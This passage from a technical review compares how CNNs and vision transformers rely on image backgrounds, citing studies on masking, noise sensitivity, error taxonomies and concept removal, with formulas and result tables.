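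A more serious problem is that the photographs came from the ImageNet training set. ViT-B/16 classified 92.37% of them correctly, compared with 84.20% of the ImageNet validation images, which are not used for training. Some of its success with backgrounds alone may come from having memorized individual photographs, not from a general link between, say, reeds and herons. The boxes also include some background, such as the snow at a wolf's feet, and Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the ViTs may have made better use of this leftover background. As in ImageNet-9, a blanked-out box still shows the object's size.

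Neither size nor accuracy explains the gap between the families. On backgrounds alone, the larger ResNet-152 scored only 1.0 point higher than ResNet-50, and ViT-L/16 only 2.1 points higher than ViT-B/16, while ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 were 12.9 points apart. ViT-B/32 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-152 on full images but did better in both other columns. Training data might explain the gap. Standard ViTs are usually pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, and Ghiasi and colleagues don't state whether theirs were.

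Another possibility is that transformers tolerate missing pixels better. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2024) cites an earlier experiment that removed half of each image at random. DeiT-S, a small transformer, kept an accuracy of 70%, while ResNet-50 fell to 0.1%. A network that tolerates blank areas will do better both without the background and without the object, which is the pattern in the table. The apparent contradiction between the two measures would then have little to do with backgrounds. To rule this out, researchers would have to blank out a random area of equal size and compare the drops in accuracy.

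The features inside CNNs and ViTs give no clear reason to expect a large difference between them. Ghiasi and colleagues found a ViT feature that responded to the grass and snow around a wolf but not to the wolf, and another that responded to the gravel around a lizard. CNNs also have background features. The ViT features stayed tied to their positions in the image until the last layer, which mixed the patches roughly as a CNN averages its feature maps. When the researchers applied the ViT's classifier to one final patch token at a time instead of the CLS token, it still classified 75.75% of images correctly on average. The background can therefore enter the final summary of the image in both kinds of network.

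### Adding noise to the object or the background

Adding noise to a region disturbs it without deleting it, which avoids some of the problems of blanking. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as bird, ship and truck, with hand-drawn masks of the objects. They kept each network's features fixed and trained a new last layer for the ten classes. Every network reached at least 90% accuracy, so differences in accuracy could not explain much.

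They then added noise either inside or outside the mask, at seven strengths. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, uses the same formula as the relative core sensitivity of Singla and colleagues but covers the whole object. They also defined a version for a single image:

$$\mathrm{iRFS} = \frac{p_{bg} - p_{fg}}{2\min(\bar p,\, 1-\bar p)}$$

Here p_bg is the probability the network assigns to the correct class when the noise is on the background, p_fg is the probability when the noise is on the object, and p̄ is their average. Suppose a ViT gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 with noise on the reeds and 0.5 with noise on the heron. The ViT's value is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. If a ResNet gives 0.4 and 0.6, the ResNet's value is −0.2 / 1.0 = −0.2, so noise on the reeds lowered the probability of "bird" more than noise on the heron did.

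Adversarial training lowered the relative foreground sensitivity of ResNets, and contrastive training, including CLIP, lowered it in both ResNets and transformers. As the noise grew stronger, transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object, but ResNets did not. The ranking of the two families may therefore depend on how much noise researchers add. In the later work by Singla and colleagues, CNNs depended more on the object than transformers did, but Ghiasi and colleagues' results for removed backgrounds suggest the opposite.

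Foreground sensitivity also depended on the object's class. In five networks of similar size, it was low for ships and birds, and noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object. If the ResNet and the transformer both rely on the sea to recognise ships, they may make the same errors when the sea is missing. A researcher could use the single-image measure to check whether the photographs on which a CNN has a much lower value than a transformer are the ones that only the CNN gets wrong, which the averages for each family can't show.

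### The kinds of photographs that cause errors

In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns in classification errors on unaltered photographs. Trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three typical images of its class and marked how it differed, choosing from 16 factors that included pose, background, lighting, texture and subcategory (such as a different breed of dog). They also described the differences in words, and the researchers used these descriptions to pick one main factor for each image.

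For each factor, the researchers calculated an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1 - \text{overall accuracy}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means errors are twice as common as usual. The ViT was 84% accurate overall, so it misclassified 16% of images. Its ratios for texture, occlusion and subcategory were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it misclassified 32% to 34% of images with those factors.

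The researchers tested about 2,200 models and found similar patterns regardless of architecture. In a closer comparison of 209 models, mostly CNNs, a model's overall accuracy largely predicted its accuracy on each factor. The models struggled with differences in subcategory, texture and shape, with blocked objects, and with images containing several objects. They did relatively well when the main difference was pose, background, colour or lighting. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that unusual backgrounds cause most errors, or that they cause far more errors in one architecture family than in the other.

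However, the background factor is a weak test of reliance. The annotators marked a different background in around 80% of images. Two herons in different reeds could qualify, although neither setting would mislead a network. Choosing one main factor per image reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Other objects also count as background, and images with several objects were among those with the most errors, so some background-driven errors probably fall under the multiple-objects factor instead.

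The typical images were also the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so "unusual" partly means unusual for a ResNet-50. The original ImageNet labels were also less reliable for the same factors that the best models handled poorly. Some of the shared pattern may therefore come from labelling mistakes, which count against every network.

A newer comparison, *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), matched the accuracies of the two families more carefully. It compared ViTs with ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows design ideas from transformers. One pair was trained on labelled images, and both models in a second pair were trained with CLIP on the same images and captions. The CLIP models had lower error ratios on ImageNet-X than the models trained on labels.

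This suggests that training has an effect, but the two kinds of training are hard to compare by error ratio because the researchers matched accuracy only within each kind. A network that gets 20% of images wrong can have an error ratio of at most 5, while one that gets 40% wrong can have at most 2.5. If the CLIP models made more errors overall, their ratios would tend to be closer to 1 even if they were no better at classifying unusual pictures.

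Two networks can also have similar error ratios without misclassifying the same images. For example, a CNN and a ViT could each misclassify a third of the images with unusual textures but have no errors in common.

### Whether they misclassify the same images

Cohen's kappa measures how often two classifiers succeed and fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, used it to compare networks with people:

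$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_1 and p_2 are their accuracies. In the example at the start of this section, each network is right on 80 of 100 images. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. In fact they are both wrong on 12 and both right on 72, so they agree on 84%. Kappa is then 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

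Tuli and colleagues tested four ViTs and one ResNet, all trained on both ImageNet-21k and the standard ImageNet, so training data can't explain much of the difference. The test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The ViTs agreed with people more than the ResNet did, and their errors were also spread across 16 categories more like people's errors. The ResNet was closer to people when the comparison included which wrong category each classifier chose. For instance, a ViT might misclassify cars about as often as people do but call them boats, while people and the ResNet call them trucks.

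The two families made different errors even after training on the same data. Tuli and colleagues suggest that attention may let a transformer ignore a distracting background, but they didn't test this. Their images make it hard to test because, as Burgert and colleagues pointed out, the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object. The ResNet's stronger preference for texture might come from the object, the background or both. Tuli and colleagues also included only one CNN, and they compared each network with people instead of with the other network.

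Fine-tuning on distorted images made both a ResNet and a ViT rely more on shape, but the ResNet's errors became less like those of people, while the ViT's barely changed. A network's preferred cues can therefore become more like people's without its errors doing so. The same could be true of background reliance.

### How networks combine evidence

Two networks might rely equally on the background but differ in how they combine it with other evidence. Jiang and colleagues studied this by dividing images into a 7 by 7 grid and blurring most of the patches. For each network, they searched for the smallest sets of clear patches that kept at least 90% of its original confidence in its answer. They then removed patches from these sets one at a time and counted how many smaller sets still kept at least half of the original confidence.

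| Network | Patches per sufficient set | Smaller sets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.1 | 5360 |
| Swin-T (a transformer) | 8.0 | 7268 |
| DeiT-S (a transformer) | 7.7 | 2408 |
| DeiT-S, taught by a CNN | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network "compositional" if its confidence falls gradually as patches of the image are removed, as it did for the ordinary transformers and ConvNeXt. They call it "disjunctive" if it needs only a few patches but can use any of several combinations, and most of the CNNs were closer to this pattern. Suppose a photograph shows a heron in a car park, with its bill visible but its body hidden. A compositional network might still give "heron" a moderate score because of the bill. A disjunctive network that recognises herons from bill and feathers, or from bill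 and reeds, might fail completely. The two networks would make different errors even if the reeds were equally important to both on average.

The difference depended less on convolution or attention than on the type of normalisation. Most older CNNs use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature channel separately, while most transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the channels together. Jiang and colleagues trained variants of ConvNeXt and Swin that differed only in which type they used. Switching to batch normalisation reduced the number of smaller sets by about 78% in both models, from 3090 to 673 in ConvNeXt and from 4276 to 943 in Swin. In ConvNeXt, the sufficient sets stayed almost the same size (6.6 and 6.5 patches), so the drop didn't happen because there were fewer patches to remove. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong activations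 dominate the decision.

Training could also move a transformer towards the CNN pattern. When DeiT-S learned partly by copying a CNN's answers, it had 468 smaller sets instead of 2408. It is therefore risky to attribute the difference between a particular ResNet and a particular ViT to attention.

To test whether networks use the same evidence, Jiang and colleagues made a heatmap for one network and revealed the highlighted pixels to another. The pixels that mattered to older CNNs generally worked for newer networks too, but ConvNeXt's pixels worked less well for the older CNNs. The researchers also averaged the predictions of a ConvNeXt (82.1% accuracy), a Swin (81.2%) and a ResNet-50 (80.0%). The average reached 82.9%, so the networks must have made some different errors. But combining three networks with the same architecture often improves accuracy too, and the researchers didn't report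 that comparison.

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) criticise the 90% rule. If a network gives its top class only 0.40, a set of patches that gives that class 0.36 qualifies, even if another class now scores 0.50. They instead searched for the smallest set of pixels that kept the network's answer the same when all other pixels were set to a fixed value. They tested 15 models on 1000 ImageNet images.

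The sets covered 5% to 8% of the image for ConvNeXt, a CNN, and for EVA, a family of large vision transformers. They covered 10% to 16% for ordinary ViTs, 13% to 14% for ResNet-152 models and 23% to 25% for Inception, an older family of CNNs. These sizes don't separate CNNs from transformers, since ConvNeXt is closer to EVA than to the other CNNs.

The positions of the pixels gave a similar picture. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap of two sets A and B with the Dice coefficient:

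$$\mathrm{DC} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

ConvNeXt's average overlap was 0.304 with a large ViT, 0.287 with EVA and 0.162 with ResNet-152. Set size affects these numbers, because a set covering 5% of an image can't have an overlap above 0.34 with one covering 24%. Still, ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, had more evidence in common with the transformers than with ResNet-152, an older CNN.

Networks needed slightly larger sets of pixels for wrong answers than for right ones. The increase was 2.6% of the image's area after allowing for differences between models. This would be roughly expected if networks usually went wrong by using scattered background cues, but an unclear object would have the same effect. In one example, the best models all labelled a grey fox "hyena", and the pixels they needed were on the fox's body, not its surroundings. In another, ConvNeXt and EVA needed nearly the same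 pixels but answered "television" and "home theater" (the official label) respectively. So two networks can make different errors even when they rely on nearly the same parts of an image.

The size of a set depends partly on how well a network copes with mostly blank images, as was also true of Ghiasi and colleagues' masks. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the large models have overfitted to small details, but the models also differed in image resolution and pretraining data, so the results can't show whether size, data or architecture is responsible. Neither they nor Jiang and colleagues measured what share of the evidence lay in the background.

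### Architecture, training data and size

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) tested 89 models in *Spuriosity Rankings* and found that the models mostly relied on backgrounds for the same classes. This suggests that architecture does not determine background reliance, because if it did, a CNN and a transformer should rely on backgrounds for different classes.

Their method builds on the features that Singla and Feizi identified in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. After extending the search to all 1000 ImageNet classes, they had 630 pairs of a class and a spurious feature, spread over 357 classes. They then scored every image x of a class c by how strongly it activated that class's spurious features:

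$$\text{spuriosity}(x,c) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

S(c) is the set of spurious features for class c, r_i(x) is the activation of feature i on image x, and μ_ic and σ_ic are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the images of the class. Suppose the only spurious feature for "otter" is water, with a mean activation of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An image of an otter in a river, with an activation of 3.0, scores 2, and an image of an otter on a rock, with an activation of 1.0, scores −2.

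For each class, the spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the 10 highest-scoring validation images minus its accuracy on the 10 lowest. All 89 models had a positive gap on average, mostly between 10 and 30 points. The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. The correlation between two models' gaps across classes averaged 0.69, so if one model does badly on otters out of water, other models probably do too. In a later experiment by Bersch and colleagues, all 35 models lost accuracy on unrelated backgrounds.

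Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matters far more than how a model is trained. The correlation supports this, but it has another possible explanation, because all the models were tested on the same photographs. If the otters on rocks are also smaller or partly hidden, all models will do worse on them, whether or not they rely on water. Each gap comes from only 20 images, though, and the resulting random variation probably lowers the correlation. A correlation of 0.69 also means that the models share only about half of the variation (0.69² = 0.48), which leaves room for differences between them.

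In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse rather than better when the spurious feature was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the highest-scoring images, presumably because these showed most of a car and the models named the car instead. Among the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-scoring images contained several labelled objects, compared with 8% of the low-scoring ones, so many of these "errors" may be correct labels for another object in the image.

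Almost all of the models had trained on ImageNet, so the study had little variation in training data. Better evidence of its effect comes from training the same network on different data. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50's BG-Gap was more than twice as large after training on the larger nine-class set as after training on ImageNet. Architecture can't explain that difference, but the tasks also differed.

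The opposite experiment keeps the data the same and changes the network. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) trained CNNs, transformers and a hybrid on the same 100 ImageNet classes with almost the same procedure. They scored each network by comparing its class vectors with WordNet. A higher score means that the classes a network treats as similar share a more specific category, such as "dog" instead of "animal". ViT-B scored 7.64, but the CNN EfficientNetV2 scored almost the same, 7.62, and the other networks scored between 7.08 and 7.58. The higher a network's score, the better its class vectors tended to predict its errors.

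Some of those similarities between classes seemed to come from backgrounds. EfficientNet treated "coral reef" and "rock beauty", a reef fish, as similar. The images that least supported the link were a reef seen from far away and a fish out of water. In the hybrid network, the class vectors for "robin" and "stage" were similar, possibly because both classes often appear against the sky. The researchers interpreted these few examples by eye, but the examples suggest that networks of different designs learn links between classes from shared backgrounds. They don't show that such links produce different errors in CNNs and transformers.

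Wang and colleagues also tested whether they could reduce the models' reliance on spurious features. They retrained the last layers of five models, including ResNets and ViTs, on the 100 lowest-spuriosity training images of each class. The average gap fell by 10 to 20 points, to below 5 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on the same number of random images didn't close the gap. Both architectures could therefore become less reliant on spurious features without changing their earlier layers. The researchers didn't check whether the models' errors became more alike. If the errors of a ResNet and a ViT still differed as much after retraining as before, a difference in background reliance could hardly have been the main cause.

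## Whether making models ignore the background reduces their errors

If relying on backgrounds causes errors, a classifier that relies on them less should make fewer errors, and the errors that disappear are the ones the background caused. Suppose a classifier labels two herons "crane", one in a car park and one in reeds. If researchers make it ignore backgrounds and it then classifies the heron in the car park correctly but still misclassifies the one in the reeds, the car park caused the first error and something other than the background must have caused the second.

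Results from training on randomised backgrounds, retraining the last layer and masking with OCCAM already partly show whether making models ignore the background reduces their errors. The methods below hide the background, penalise the network for responding to it, or delete the concepts that encode it.

### Masking pixels and masking features

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, compared removing the background at two different stages. Their classifiers had to identify the species in photographs from CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. For images with changed backgrounds, they used Waterbirds, whose birds come from CUB, but kept the 200 species as labels. A segmentation network trained on bird outlines produced the masks.

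Pixel masking blanks the background before the image enters the classifier. Late-feature masking runs the classifier on the full image and blanks the background positions just before the final layers:

$$y_{\text{pixel}} = g\big(h(x \odot m)\big), \qquad y_{\text{late}} = g\big(h(x) \odot m'\big)$$

x is the image, and m is the mask, with 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. The function h produces the last grid of features, m′ is the mask shrunk to the size of that grid, and g turns the features into class scores. The table gives accuracy after the researchers had trained all layers with the masking in place.

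| Network | What they masked | Ordinary backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Nothing | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Late features | 88.8% | 78.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Pixels | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B | Nothing | 89.4% | 68.4% |
| ViT-B | Late features | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| ViT-B | Pixels | 91.4% | 88.8% |

Pixel masking cut the ViT's error rate on swapped backgrounds from 31.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of about two-thirds. On ordinary photographs the rate fell from 10.6% to 8.6%, or by about a fifth. For ConvNeXt the reductions were 45% on swapped backgrounds and 7% on ordinary ones. These reductions are net of any errors that masking introduced. The background evidently caused many errors when it was misleading but rather few when it was normal. For birds, hiding it did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs.

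All 200 classes are birds, so every error that masking removed was a confusion between two species. The taxonomies of ImageNet errors would probably class many of these as fine-grained, even though the background caused them.

A blank area can itself affect the prediction, so masking does more than remove information. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes a picture from which the researchers had painted out a garden spider. The network labelled the background patches "spider web". When the researchers covered the spider's former position with a mask, the label of those patches changed to "garden spider". This was a single picture and the cause is unknown, but it is a good reason to train a network on masked images before testing it on them.

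### Why late masking leaks

Late-feature masking raised accuracy on swapped backgrounds by only 6.4 points for the ViT and 2.2 for ConvNeXt. Wang and Lu found that by the last layer, background information has often moved into the vectors for the patches on the bird. Suppose one of these vectors is 70% bird and 30% water. Late masking deletes the vectors for the water patches but leaves that 30%, which the final layers can still use.

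If this is the reason, masking earlier should let less background information through. Aniraj and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a smaller ConvNeXt. Its accuracy on swapped backgrounds was 77.2% with masking after the last stage of the network, 81.2% with masking one stage earlier and 88.0% with pixel masking. In the largest ConvNeXt, masking one stage earlier made almost no difference (79.4% and 79.7%), so most of the mixing in that model must happen before both points.

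These leaks also occur in networks without attention, such as ConvNeXt. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, measured the leaks in ten networks on a retrieval task, where the features of one object have to match those of another object of the same kind. They averaged the features over the same positions on the object each time and changed only the pixels outside it. Turning those pixels grey lowered the share of correct matches from 75.1% to 44.2% for a ViT and from 68.2% to 45.0% for a ConvNeXt. Some of this drop may come from the grey fill, which also gets into the object's features.

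### Finding the object, then classifying it

Pixel masking requires a mask for every new image, and most datasets lack the object outlines needed to train a segmentation network. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns to make its own masks from class labels alone.

The first stage is a ViT that processes the whole image, because the surroundings can help locate an object. It assigns each patch to the background or to one of K object parts, and training encourages each part to look similar across images. The model then merges the parts into a binary mask s, with 1 for each selected patch and 0 for the rest.

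The second stage is another ViT, which classifies the image from the selected patches only. In every layer, it adds the following term to the attention score between patches i and j:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty, & s_i = 0 \text{ or } s_j = 0 \\ 0, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

CCI uses this block. Because it applies from the first layer, background information cannot reach the object's patches. The two stages train together. A binary mask gives no useful gradient, so the model computes the prediction with the mask but computes the weight updates with the softer scores behind it. Classification errors in the second stage can therefore improve the selection in the first.

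On CUB bird photographs with swapped backgrounds, the two-stage model reached 86.2% accuracy. A fine-tuned DINOv2 network without masking reached 68.4%, and PDiscoFormer, the late-masking model on which the first stage is based, reached about 76%. On ordinary CUB photographs, the two-stage model reached 90.4%, about 1.2 points less than the fine-tuned DINOv2.

PDiscoFormer can leak background information because it applies its mask late and because the mask is soft, which leaves background positions a small weight. Aniraj and colleagues tested the two causes separately in a two-stage version with four parts. Removing the second stage, which leaves only late masking, lowered accuracy on swapped backgrounds from 86.1% to 76.0%. Keeping both stages but using soft masks lowered it only to 85.7%, so nearly all of the leak came from late masking.

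However, late masking can exceed 76%. In the 2023 experiments, the late-masked ViT in the table combined its CLS token with the average of its patch tokens. When the researchers used only the patch tokens and fine-tuned the whole network, late masking reached 84.5%. That network used masks learned from human outlines, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the two-stage model, but how a network summarises its features clearly matters too.

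The researchers also tested the two-stage model on ImageNet-9.

| Model | Original photographs | Background from own class | Background from random class | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 97.3% | 92.1% | 87.4% | 4.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 98.1% | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 98.3% | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 |
| Two-stage model | 97.5% | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 |

Both DINOv2 models had larger gaps between their accuracy on helpful and random backgrounds than ResNet-152, a standard CNN. The researchers conclude that more advanced pretraining doesn't by itself make a model robust to backgrounds. That seems right, but a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean more errors. DINOv2 ViT-B was almost exactly as accurate as ResNet-152 on random backgrounds, and its gap was larger mostly because it was more accurate on helpful ones. DINOv2 ViT-L was more accurate than ResNet-152 on both.

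The two-stage model's smaller gap does reflect fewer errors. It misclassified 8.9% of the objects on random backgrounds, compared with 12.9% for DINOv2 ViT-B, and did no worse on helpful backgrounds. But it was no more accurate on the ordinary photographs in the full ImageNet test, where it scored 84.3% and DINOv2 ViT-B scored 84.6%. Either backgrounds had caused few of the errors on these photographs, or ignoring the background prevented some errors but caused about as many others by removing useful context.

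The guarantee also covers only the second stage. The first stage still processes the whole image and can select the wrong patches. On MetaShift, where the training pictures mostly show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, a version with eight parts used one for indoor objects. Dropping that part raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%. On chest X-rays, where drainage tubes can indicate a collapsed lung, one part covered the centre of the chest and often contained tubes. Shortcuts on the patient's body are hard to remove with any mask that keeps the body. The method also needs two passes through a network for every image.

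### Moving relevance maps onto the object

An earlier approach leaves the input intact and changes what the network responds to. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) fine-tuned ViTs so that their relevance heatmaps would fall on the object.

They computed the map from the attention weights A in each layer:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

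∇A is the effect of each attention weight on the class score. The plus sign sets negative products to zero, and E_h averages over the layer's attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights. The map R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer adds its contribution. After the last layer, the row for the CLS token gives the relevance of each patch.

Fine-tuning then minimises a sum of three penalties:

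$$L = 0.8\,(2L_{\text{bg}} + 0.3L_{\text{fg}}) + 0.2L_{\text{cls}}$$

L_bg is the squared relevance of the background patches, and L_fg is the squared shortfall of the object patches from a relevance of 1. L_cls rewards confidence in the class that the network predicts, which keeps its predictions from drifting. If a background patch of reeds and an object patch of heron both have a relevance of 0.5, each has a squared error of 0.25, but the reeds contribute 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 inside the brackets and the heron only 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. Fine-tuning therefore lowers the relevance of the reeds more than it raises that of the heron.

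The procedure used 1500 training images, three from each of 500 classes. Averaged over seven ViTs, accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, and by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on ordinary ImageNet. The results were about as good when an automatic method supplied the masks.

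Fine-tuning raised ViT-B's accuracy on ObjectNet from 35.1% to 42.2%, which removed only about a tenth of its errors. The corrected errors included a lemon on grass that a network had labelled "golf ball" and a porcupine by the sea labelled "sea lion". Accuracy fell on other classes, and Chefer and colleagues suggest that some of these depend more on context.

Making a network use more of the object can evidently improve accuracy even without a penalty for using the background. When the researchers left out that penalty (L_bg), ViT-B still reached 39.7% accuracy on ObjectNet, which gave it well over half of the full gain, and lost no accuracy on ImageNet. Adding the penalty raised accuracy by the remaining 2.5 points on ObjectNet and by another 5.0 on ImageNet-A, but lowered it by 1.2 points on ImageNet. For DeiT-B, another ViT, the penalty accounted for most of the gain.

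The new relevance maps matched the objects' outlines better, but the training had rewarded that match. A network whose map falls on the bird may still use the water, so the accuracy figures are better evidence.

### Removing shortcut concepts

Reliance on the background is easier to edit in a concept bottleneck model. The model first computes a list of concepts that people can inspect, and then a simple layer predicts the label from that list. If "beach" adds to the score for "waterbird", someone can delete that concept.

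In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested whether deleting spurious concepts is enough. They used PIP-Net, a CNN-based model whose 100 to 200 concepts are recurring image patches, and Post-hoc CBM, a CLIP-based model with about 10 to 30 named concepts. Six people marked the concepts that seemed spurious, and the researchers removed those concepts. The table shows the results on Waterbirds.

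| | PIP-Net, average | PIP-Net, worst group | Post-hoc CBM, average | Post-hoc CBM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.3% | 71.9% | 63.5% | 25.8% |
| Concepts removed | 92.6% | 74.4% | 61.2% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 92.4% | 72.5% | 66.9% | 33.2% |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 93.7% | 79.4% | 73.6% | 51.9% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM much worse. It can fail because the remaining concepts may still encode the removed ones. With "beach" gone, a concept such as "gull-like body" may still respond to the sea if gulls usually appear over it. A model may also have relied so heavily on its shortcuts that the remaining concepts aren't enough for a good prediction. This probably affected Post-hoc CBM more because its list of concepts was so short. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, a shorter account of the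 method from ICLR 2025, similarly attributes the problem to incomplete or entangled concepts.

Ordinary retraining doesn't stop models from relying on the background, because the background still predicts the label in the training images. After the concepts "beach", "harbor" and "lake" were removed, Post-hoc CBM relied on "water" instead.

CBDebug, the researchers' own method, therefore changes the training data as well. It records how strongly each training image activates the removed concepts, and trains a small model to tell the real pairs of activations and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If η is the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

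$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

A waterbird on a beach is typical of the real data, so η might be 0.2 and its weight 0.25. A waterbird on grass is more typical of the shuffled data, so η might be 0.8 and its weight 4, which makes it count 16 times as much in training as the beach image. CBDebug also adds pieces of the unwanted backgrounds to images with low weights without changing their labels. For example, it might add bamboo to an image of a waterbird over water. The background then predicts the label less well, as in last-layer retraining on balanced pictures.

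This raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points for PIP-Net and 26.1 for Post-hoc CBM. The second figure is unreliable, because results for Post-hoc CBM varied a great deal between runs, and the weights alone did slightly better than the full method (55.6%). Average accuracy rose too. On the CelebA faces, however, with a language model choosing the concepts to remove, CBDebug lowered Post-hoc CBM's average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7% while raising its worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%. The researchers chose all of these datasets for their known shortcuts, so the gains don't show how many ordinary errors the method would remove.

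### When the background is useful evidence

When an object is too small, blurred or hidden to recognise from its own pixels, ignoring the background discards some of the best evidence of what it is. In Meivar and Avidan's retrieval tests, greying out the background reduced accuracy to an average of 80% of its original level for the largest third of objects and 20% for the smallest third.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue that a classifier should use the context when it helps and ignore it when it misleads. Their method, RCOR, starts with a detector that draws boxes around likely objects without naming them. Each box k has a score w_k for how much its content looks like an object. A classifier then labels each cropped box, with confidence p_k, and separately labels the whole image, with confidence p_F. RCOR picks the crop with the highest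 product w_k p_k and uses its label if

$$w_k\,p_k > w_1\,p_F$$

where w_1 is the highest object score in the image. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole image.

Two pictures tested with CLIP show why the labels from the crop and the whole image are both useful. For a picture of a car, CLIP labelled the crop "plug" with a confidence of 0.46 and the whole image "car" with 0.80. For a picture of an apple, it labelled the crop "apple" with 0.99 and the whole image "tennis ball" with 0.89. If the chosen crop also has the highest object score, the weights cancel and RCOR takes the label with the higher confidence, which was correct for both pictures.

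The researchers tested RCOR with a small ConvNeXt and with SigLIP2, a CLIP-type model. Neither had extra training on crops.

| Test images | ConvNeXt, whole image | ConvNeXt, crop | ConvNeXt, RCOR | SigLIP2, whole image | SigLIP2, crop | SigLIP2, RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
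| CounterAnimals, usual backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| CounterAnimals, unusual backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |

Using only the crop lowered SigLIP2's accuracy by 5.0 points on ImageNet and 17.1 on Hard ImageNet, a subset of classes whose objects are strongly linked to their backgrounds. RCOR recovered almost all of the lost accuracy and kept most of the gains on unusual pictures. Some of the loss came from the detector's poor bounding boxes. When the researchers gave the detector the correct class name, RCOR was more accurate than using the whole image on Hard ImageNet too, but a real system wouldn't know that name. Part of RCOR's gain on ordinary images may also come from combining two predictions.

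On CounterAnimals, cropping reduced the gap between usual and unusual backgrounds from 15.6 to 11.5 points for ConvNeXt and from 9.5 to 7.9 points for SigLIP2. Most of the gap remained, as it did with OCCAM, which again suggests that the animals in the photos with unusual backgrounds are themselves harder to recognise.

As with OCCAM, cropping may help largely because it enlarges the object. Standard classifier tests crop the centre of each image, a step that Janouskova and colleagues left out of their whole-image baseline but report separately. For ConvNeXt on ObjectNet, centre crops gained 11.8 points and crops around detected objects gained 13.6. On ImageNet-A, the gains were 3.4 and 19.6 points, so finding the object mattered much more there.

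For some classes, an expert would use the setting as part of the evidence. Many fungi, for example, grow only in certain habitats. On a dataset of fungi, a ConvNeXt trained and tested on crops scored 45.0%, one that used whole images scored 47.6%, and RCOR scored 48.2%.

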